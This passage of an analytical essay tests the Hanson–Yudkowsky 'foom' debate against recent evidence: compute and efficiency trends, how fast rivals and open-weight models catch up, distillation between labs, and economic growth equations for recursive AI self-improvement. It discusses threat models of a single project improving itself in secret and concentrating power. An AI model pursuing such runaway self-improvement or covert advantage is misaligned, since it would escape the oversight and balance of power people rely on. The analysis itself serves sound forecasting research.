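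| Quantity | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | About 5 times as much |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times as high |
| Cost of running the newest models | 3 to 18 times as high |
| Price of a fixed test score | Falls to between a fifth and a tenth |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 14 to 15 points |
| METR horizon, doubling every 7 months | 3.3 times as long |
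| METR horizon, doubling every 4 months | 8 times as long |
| METR horizon, doubling every 89 days | 17 times as long |

The figure for training compute is Epoch AI's, and Ord used an older estimate of fourfold. Five times the compute and three times the efficiency give 15 times as much "effective" compute each year. If that explained all the progress in METR's horizons, doubling effective compute would lengthen the horizon by about 35% at the slowest of METR's three disputed rates, 70% at the middle rate and slightly more than 100% at the fastest. By this measure, returns diminish at the two slower rates but not at the fastest. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

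*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the cost of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A score that costs $100 this year should cost between $10 and $20 next year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest model would rise from $100 to between $300 and $1,800, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. This fits Hanson's view that gains spread, since followers soon get last year's ability cheaply. It also means that only rich companies can stay at the frontier, which he emphasised less.

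Rising inputs also make it hard to tell why progress speeds up. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI-assisted research. Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

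### Moore's law and the rising cost of ideas

Computer chips show the same problem over a longer period. Moore's law is the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind this trend by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s. Chips improved exponentially only because research effort grew by about 7% a year, which offset an equally fast fall in the rate of progress per researcher.

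Economists describe this with an equation that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI:

growth rate of *A* = δ*R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort. The constant δ sets the overall pace, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The β here, unrelated to Hoffmann's, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As *A* rises, the denominator grows, so *R* must also grow to keep the growth rate the same.

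For chips, an 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling required about 14% more effort than the last. If λ is 1, this corresponds to a β of about 0.19. If chip makers had stopped increasing their research effort, each doubling would instead have taken 14% longer than the one before. Progress would have continued, but much more slowly. After ten more doublings, the next would have taken nearly eight years instead of two.

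AI research has also used up some easy one-time gains. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Hoffmann's team corrected that balance in 2022.

Bloom's result partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. It fits Hanson's account of innovation as the work of many people, paid for by a growing economy, and suggests that a small isolated team would soon fall behind. But Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that the smooth growth of computing depended on human engineers who thought at a fixed speed. Bloom's figures show that it also depended on a rapid increase in the number of engineers. If AI systems could take over the engineers' work, research effort might grow much faster than 7% a year, though the AI systems would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

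### If inputs grow more slowly

Developers can't multiply training compute by five every year indefinitely. Ord listed electricity, chip production and training data as possible limits besides money. At fivefold annual growth, developers reach 90 times today's compute in just under three years. At 50% annual growth, the same increase takes 11 years, and the million-fold increase in Kaplan's example takes 34 years instead of less than nine. Better algorithms would shorten these times, as they do now.

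A slowdown would help Hanson's case against foom because, with less new hardware each year, the leading developer would improve more slowly and rivals would have more time to copy its methods. But it would also postpone the machine-driven economic growth he predicted, unless existing systems were already cheap and capable enough to replace most workers. Christiano's timetable would also be delayed, because he expected investment to keep rising as AI became more valuable, though his prediction that weaker systems come first could still prove correct.

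A slowdown would close off the route that has worked best so far, training larger models, but would leave open the one Yudkowsky originally proposed, finding a much more efficient way to think. Ord observed that people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so better learning methods must be possible. A large company could use such a method at full scale almost at once. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow gradual progress without removing the risk of a sudden jump.

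A slowdown in compute growth would also help to separate the effects of compute from those of better methods. If METR's time horizons kept doubling at the old rate while compute grew at only 50% a year, most of the progress would have to come from better methods, as Yudkowsky originally expected. If horizons slowed along with compute, that would favour Hanson's emphasis on resources, at least until AI systems could do most of the research themselves.

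## How large developers' leads have been and how fast advances spread

If one company combined huge amounts of hardware with a secret insight, its lead would depend on how quickly others found or copied that insight. Hanson expected leaks, common standards and trade to keep developers close together, while Yudkowsky expected most of an AI's gains to stay inside the project that built it. Since 2019, rivals have usually matched a leading language model within a year, and recently within a few months.

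### From GPT-2 to o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps over nine months to give others time to prepare, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Meanwhile, students at two universities recreated the withheld model. One, in Munich, decided not to publish his version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published theirs that August (*OpenGPT-2*). The computing cost about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

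GPT-3 needed far more computing power. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces how nine models of this kind spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, but seems to have delayed announcing it by nine months. Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. The final training run for OPT-175B cost roughly $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved.

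| Leading model | First better model from another company | First comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | – | OpenGPT-2, after 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, after 7 months | OPT-175B, after 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, after 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 3 months | Updated DeepSeek-R1, after 5 months |

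The comparisons of GPT-4 and o1 with other companies' models come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. The lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations, that GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out and that competition has become much fiercer since.

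Epoch counted models rather than companies, which makes the leads look shorter. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. OpenAI led again from April to October 2025 with o3, o3-pro and GPT-5. Epoch also counted any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. At the 14 points a year Epoch measured, seven weeks of progress amount to about two points, which is less than the margin of error on most models' scores.

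### How to calculate a lag

Researchers measure a model's lag as the time between the date the leaders first reached its score and the date it was released. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the lag doesn't measure how long GLM-5.2's successors will take to reach that score.

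Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed ones. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

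Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why this choice matters. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. But Kimi's true score could have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so the two models may have been equally good. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

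Lags also vary with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured them for computer hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

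AISI considered the network test weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. It also warned that future open-weight models might not match the unusually large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still far behind the leading American models.

Results can conflict even for a single model. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it scored only 47 on a revised version of the Artificial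 Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer than they are. Epoch cites evidence that these models do relatively worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but this is a good reason to treat four months as a low estimate of the lag in practical work.

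### How advances reach rivals

In 2008, Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the factors that narrow the winner's margin. Both have been strong in AI. Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published a better way to balance model size and training data. Rethink Priorities estimates that this balance alone cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by about two-thirds.

Advances sometimes spread just because other developers learn that a method works. DeepMind and Google already had the staff, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, but Rethink Priorities thinks they mainly didn't know how useful it would be. If OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, other developers might have taken another six months to discover either result, with an estimated range of one to 18 months.

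Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who helped write OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees. A few experienced people may be enough to copy a model. Rethink Priorities estimated that, to reproduce GPT-3, a team with about $10 million for computing would have needed only four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models.

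Shared standards make it easier for developers to use what others have learned. Most build transformers, so an improvement to one company's training method can often help another. Many also buy Nvidia's chips. The chips Meta used to copy GPT-3 could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used, and Nvidia sold them to both companies' competitors.

Developers sell access to their models because they need the income, so a leader's products can help its competitors as well as its customers. In Hanson's terms, this is a form of interdependence. For example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude to develop its training systems and to research new model designs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

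Publishing a model's weights spreads an advance furthest, because others can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not always get as far. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models.

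*Distillation* is the most disputed channel. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the answer. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing products.

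### DeepSeek

DeepSeek used nearly all of these channels, and OpenAI gained only a few months by keeping o1's training method secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. An updated version in May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, almost the same as the full o1's 142.7.

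DeepSeek began with V3, a transformer trained on general text. Epoch estimates that V3 used about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet it scored 133 on the index to GPT-4's 126. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so DeepSeek could use better chips and everything others had published in between. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train V3 to reason, which produced R1. It used R1's answers to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and it published R1's weights and the method, which made its advance available to everyone, including OpenAI.

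American agencies attribute part of this success to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had taken reasoning and other skills from American models since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. Infobae reported that in October 2026 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek 12.1 million exchanges with Claude over 14 days in July. DeepSeek had allegedly redirected some of its own users' requests to Claude. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July, many with an added instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning.

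Several Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation, and the accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. Even if the accusations are accurate, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of DeepSeek's progress came from distillation and how much from its own reinforcement learning. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. According to the article, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

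A leading developer can also make distillation harder. Anthropic said new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Unnamed sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to GPT-6 Astra, but no public technical evidence confirms this. If the sources are right, one company's safeguards cannot stop capabilities from spreading while a competitor sells a similar model with weaker defences.

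### The dispute over trading knowledge

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could easily share what they had learned, because each would in effect think in its own language. Developers have since found several ways for AIs to share it, each of which works under different conditions.

| Method | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Developers train an existing network further for a new task, or connect it to another network | Access to the weights and some new training |
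| Weight merging | They average the weights of two or more networks | The same design and usually the same trained starting point |
| Distillation | They train one model on another's answers | Access to the answers, but not to the weights |

Transfer learning is now routine. For example, developers can connect a trained image-recognition network to a trained language model, then train the pair to describe photographs. This is much closer to Hanson's market in reusable parts than to every project starting from scratch.

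Weight merging partly supports Yudkowsky. When developers train two networks separately, a weight in one rarely has the same function as the weight in the same position in the other, so averaging the networks' weights usually produces a useless network. If both networks began as copies of one trained model, they still represent information similarly enough for averaging to work. Merging therefore depends on a common origin as well as a common design.

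Yudkowsky's view also fits how developers make new flagship models. They often train a large network from scratch instead of building on the old model's weights. They would have less reason to bear this expense if learned knowledge were as easy to transfer as ordinary software. However, they do keep the data, code and methods, and they often use old models to produce training material for new ones.

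Hanson was right that advances would spread between projects, which was the most important point for a local takeoff. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers without understanding that model's weights. This method, called distillation, works even between different architectures. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's gains would stay inside one project because they would be hard to share. Distillation does fail if the leader stops outsiders from using the model at all, as a project trying to outgrow the world in secret probably would.

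### Why public leads may be misleading

Hanson also lists factors that widen the gap between competitors, such as how much work they do before anyone can compare the results. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected partners had already been using it to find software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Early access to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon was also restricted.

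Epoch's index covers only models with enough public test results, so it can miss the best ones. Suppose a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good model four months later. If the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, the rival is seven months behind. But private use does not lengthen the lead if the rival also waited three months before release.

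Developers also have more reason to keep their methods secret as the stakes rise. In 2022 Rethink Priorities was 70% confident that the leading laboratories would publish less than before. It thought that delays in announcing GPT-3 and Gopher had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. Developers now also try to hide their models' reasoning from anyone who would use it to train another model. These measures reduce the information leaks that Hanson's argument relied on, though they do not stop employees from changing jobs.

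Unequal resources, another factor on the list, have had a mixed effect. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used eleven times as many for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is much less certain. Kimi scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. A follower can therefore nearly match an older model with far fewer chips. But a company with more chips can run more copies of its model and more experiments at once, and it keeps that advantage even if a rival matches its test score.

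Legal barriers make it harder for some competitors to get those chips. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American rules on renting them to Chinese companies had apparently delayed Zhipu's releases. Together with stronger defences against distillation, the rules might lengthen China's lag behind American developers from between three and six months to about nine. They would not move any one American developer further ahead of the others.

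If a developer with a seven-week lead pauses training for two weeks for safety while its rivals continue, its lead may shrink to five weeks. The developer would lose less time if its researchers kept working on other things, and none if everyone paused together.

The main doubt about Hanson's case is how much a developer might gain from a short lead. Seven weeks is longer than many of the takeoffs Yudkowsky had in mind, so the frequent changes of leader do not rule out foom. They are evidence against it mainly because no company has yet turned a lead of a few weeks into a much larger one.

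A leader's advantage could grow if it kept private a model that greatly sped up its own research. Suppose the model made research five times as fast, and rivals took three months to develop an equally good one. In those three months, the leader would do as much research as it previously did in fifteen, while its rivals would do only three months' worth. Whether the gap then kept growing would depend on how much of the leader's new work the rivals could copy.

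## Whether self-improvement is ordinary research and development: the models

A developer whose model speeds up its research gains a lasting advantage only if the extra research keeps producing improvements. Several groups have used economists' standard equation for this relationship to examine foom's causal claim that an AI improving itself would improve faster and faster.

### The objection and the reply

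The objection is that tools have always helped people make better tools. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, gives the examples of smiths using iron to make more and better iron, railways carrying materials for more track, and programmers writing software with software. AI researchers have also used AI for years. On this view, an AI that improves AI continues ordinary research and development, and should bring the usual returns. Hanson had made much the same point using Engelbart as an example.

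The essay calls this pattern weak recursion. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its own successor without people. The author thinks this has never happened. Even after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, the author saw almost no evidence of strong recursion in AI.

The reply is that earlier tools left the thinking to people, and the number of researchers grows slowly. American research effort grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014. Bloom's team found that chip makers had needed more and more research effort to keep improving chips at the same rate. If AI could replace the researchers, a developer could add more by buying chips. It could also add more through research, by finding an algorithm that runs more copies of the AI on the chips it has, so research would produce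 its own main input.

AI self-improvement can cause runaway growth only if AI replaces nearly all of the human work. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a 2019 result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, automating invention makes growth accelerate without limit only if the automation is complete. Otherwise growth stays steady, provided the remaining human tasks matter enough. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work on every project and machines do the rest instantly. Projects would finish ten times as fast, but improving the machines further could not speed them up. Ordinary tools can therefore bring a very large gain without causing runaway growth.

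### The growth equation

The equation that Tadepalli applied to AI can also take this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

The left side is the speed at which technology, *A*, improves. In AI, *A* might be the amount of useful work that software gets from a chip. The constant *c* replaces δ. As before, *R* is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, *c* · *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>.

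As long as people do the research, *R* does not depend on *A*. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. If research effort instead grows by a steady percentage each year, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, or *r*.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R*, with the constant of proportion absorbed into *c*, gives:

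d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The growth rate is now *c* · *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as *A* rises. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1. Whether *r* is above 1 is close to Yudkowsky's question about *k*, in a form that people can try to measure.

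Two cases with λ = 1 show how much the growth of *A* depends on β. In both, the first doubling of *A* takes one year, and each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−1</sup> times as long as the one before.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.23 times |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 8 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |
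| Time for all further doublings together | Finite | Infinite |

With β = 0.7, an infinite number of doublings would take 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … years, or about 5.3 years in total. Infinite progress is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. With β = 1.3, AI research slows down, but research by a fixed number of humans would slow down much more, with each doubling taking about 2.5 times as long as the last.

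The accelerating case also begins slowly. The second doubling takes nearly ten months, and *A* grows about 500,000-fold before its doubling time falls to a week. A self-sustaining loop could therefore give people several years of warning. Foom would require a much faster start, a much smaller β, or a sudden gain from another source.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time between one improvement and the next the generation time. He shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose every doubling needs a new model that takes at least three months to train. The case with β = 0.7 would hit that minimum at the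 eighth doubling. From then on, *A* would still grow extremely fast, by a factor of 16 a year, but its growth rate would stop rising.

The equation also assumes that doubling *A* doubles research effort. Tadepalli replaces this assumption with η, the percentage by which AI research input per unit of compute rises when *A* rises by 1%. If AI already does all the research, progress accelerates only when ηλ is larger than β. With an η of 0.6, the case with β = 0.7 would not accelerate. While people still do some tasks, the result also depends on how quickly better technology automates those tasks.

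A third assumption in the worked cases is that λ equals 1, so that a million AI researchers make a million times as much progress as one. If λ were 0.7, doubling their number would raise the pace by only 62%. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments with many agents working in parallel. The agents often solved problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly and may sometimes have stopped. He concluded that models of an intelligence explosion greatly overestimate the benefit of extra copies, although he had less experimental data than he wanted. The agents in the experiments were also all equally capable, whereas an improving AI would produce better researchers as well as more of them.

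Finally, β may change. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so ideas for improving it must eventually run out, but a breakthrough like the transformer could make them easier to find for a while. Two parameters fitted to past progress cannot predict either change.

### Estimates of the returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for the American economy and for several kinds of software. These included Stockfish, an open-source chess program; SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions; and linear programming software, which finds the best way to divide limited resources.

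| Field and period | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests of new versions per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
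| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability. All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Each estimate also combines a single figure for progress over the whole period with prior assumptions about which values were likely.

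Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. Its estimated *r* is slightly below 1, though the error is large enough that the true value could be above 1. Simply dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing gives a misleading *r* of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the careful estimates are close to the simple ones, perhaps because a single figure leaves little room for correction.

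The figure for the American economy is no more reliable than the others. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. Researchers may also move into fields that already look promising, which would distort any of these estimates.

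Forethought's papers express more confidence that the loop could run away. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that fully automated AI research might overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled such an explosion using four quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the losses from working in parallel. They guessed that software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time.

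Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence that returns are high. Their main forecast is also milder than Yudkowsky's. Fitting three years of progress at the recent pace into one year would be a dramatic change, but it would not take one system from obscurity to world domination within weeks.

Others are more sceptical. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop in 2026 and found that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, while each unit of progress cost more than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour or computing power could weaken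 the feedback from better AI to better algorithms.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going without more outside resources. This can be consistent with estimates of *r* near 1, because *r* covers only the step from research effort to better technology, while Naam also counts diminishing returns at the other steps, such as how much a better model speeds up research. He added that forecasters had often underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

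Besiroglu and Erdil, who both worked on the estimates of *r*, also doubt that an intelligence explosion is a useful idea. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu told Patel that using the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines supplied far more power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed as well. Both researchers do expect explosive economic growth, which puts them close to Hanson's position in 2008.

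### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait for a chance to run an experiment. To include this, economists replace *R* with a combination of research labour, *L*, and research compute, *K*:

*R* = [*a* · *L*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) · *K*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

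The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near 0, every project needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute caps what extra labour can achieve, but there is no cap when σ is above 1.

The table shows how much research effort increases when labour rises and compute does not, with *a* = 0.5. The values for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are limiting values of the formula.

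| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies from how they change their mix of researchers and chips as wages and the price of compute change. In the first version of their model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so software progress could accelerate without more chips. The second version accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on models as large as the newest ones. It gave a σ close to 0, which would stop the loop almost completely unless compute grew too.

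The two results conflict because they count compute differently. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size. But if its newest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grew with compute is a reason to doubt that they can, since small tests would have understated that advantage. Whitfill and Wu warned that their data on wages and research compute were limited, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

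Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could support more experiments and training times could shrink as the loop continued. This helps only if developers do not use up the savings by training larger models.

The bottleneck may also affect some kinds of research more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents will find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the initial training on general text, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They can try thousands of ways to prompt a finished model or connect it to tools at much lower cost. Those easy gains might produce a burst of progress that ends when they run out.

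METR saw no sign that a serious shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress at Anthropic during the following twelve months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was not confident of this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts disagree wildly about the bottleneck. One test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure σ more directly.

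Even a σ near 0 would not stop AI progress while developers kept buying chips, but the supply of hardware would limit the pace of software research, much as the number of people limited earlier research. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes that supply. In it, AI ability depends on effective compute, the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research on chips and software, and investors spend more on both. These changes bring the next increase sooner. According to Davidson and Houlden, this model covers partial automation, hardware research and compute spending, while their later joint model covers software after full automation in more detail.

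Partial automation spreads the speed-up over time. If AI does a fifth of the research tasks, then half, then nearly all, research accelerates before any system can work alone, which is why Davidson could expect a takeoff of about three years without a sudden jump. The model gives a mechanism for Christiano's view that progress would be continuous but fast. Its results depend on guesses about how much compute each level of ability requires.

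### Several developers in the same loop

In these equations, *A* could stand for one company's software or the whole industry's, and several companies could be in the accelerating case at once. An *r* above 1 would therefore support Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement without establishing his claim that one project would win.

It would make a lead more valuable, however. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, one starts six months after the other, and neither copies anything. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year, the leader's technology compares with the follower's like this:

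| Time since the leader started | Leader's advantage, β = 0.7 | Leader's advantage, β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 years | 2.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 22 times | 1.2 times |

In the accelerating case, the gap widens even though the follower improves itself just as well. But the leader would have to keep its methods secret for years while its advantage was still small. If the follower copied enough of them to cut its delay from six months to one month, the leader's advantage after five years would be only about 2.1 times, instead of 22 times.

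How widely power spreads also depends on where the bottleneck is. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. They expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, since a developer could run it on chips it already has. If all three loops are necessary, they expect power to spread across many countries and industries. This resembles Hanson's argument about trade, because the leader would depend on suppliers who also gain from its growth. A shortage of compute would still favour whichever developer already owned the most chips.

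*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also models the wider economy, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Both effects can offset diminishing returns, so growth might become explosive across the economy even if AI research could not sustain an explosion by itself. Such growth would be closer to Hanson's global takeoff than to foom.

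Hanson did not accept the reported acceleration at face value. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (November 2026), he listed other explanations people had offered, including a one-time jump and companies training for the tests. He granted that a single AI far better than all others at military and security programming could upset the balance of power, but thought this would be much less of a problem if many firms sold similar abilities to most customers.

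## What the automation of AI research shows so far

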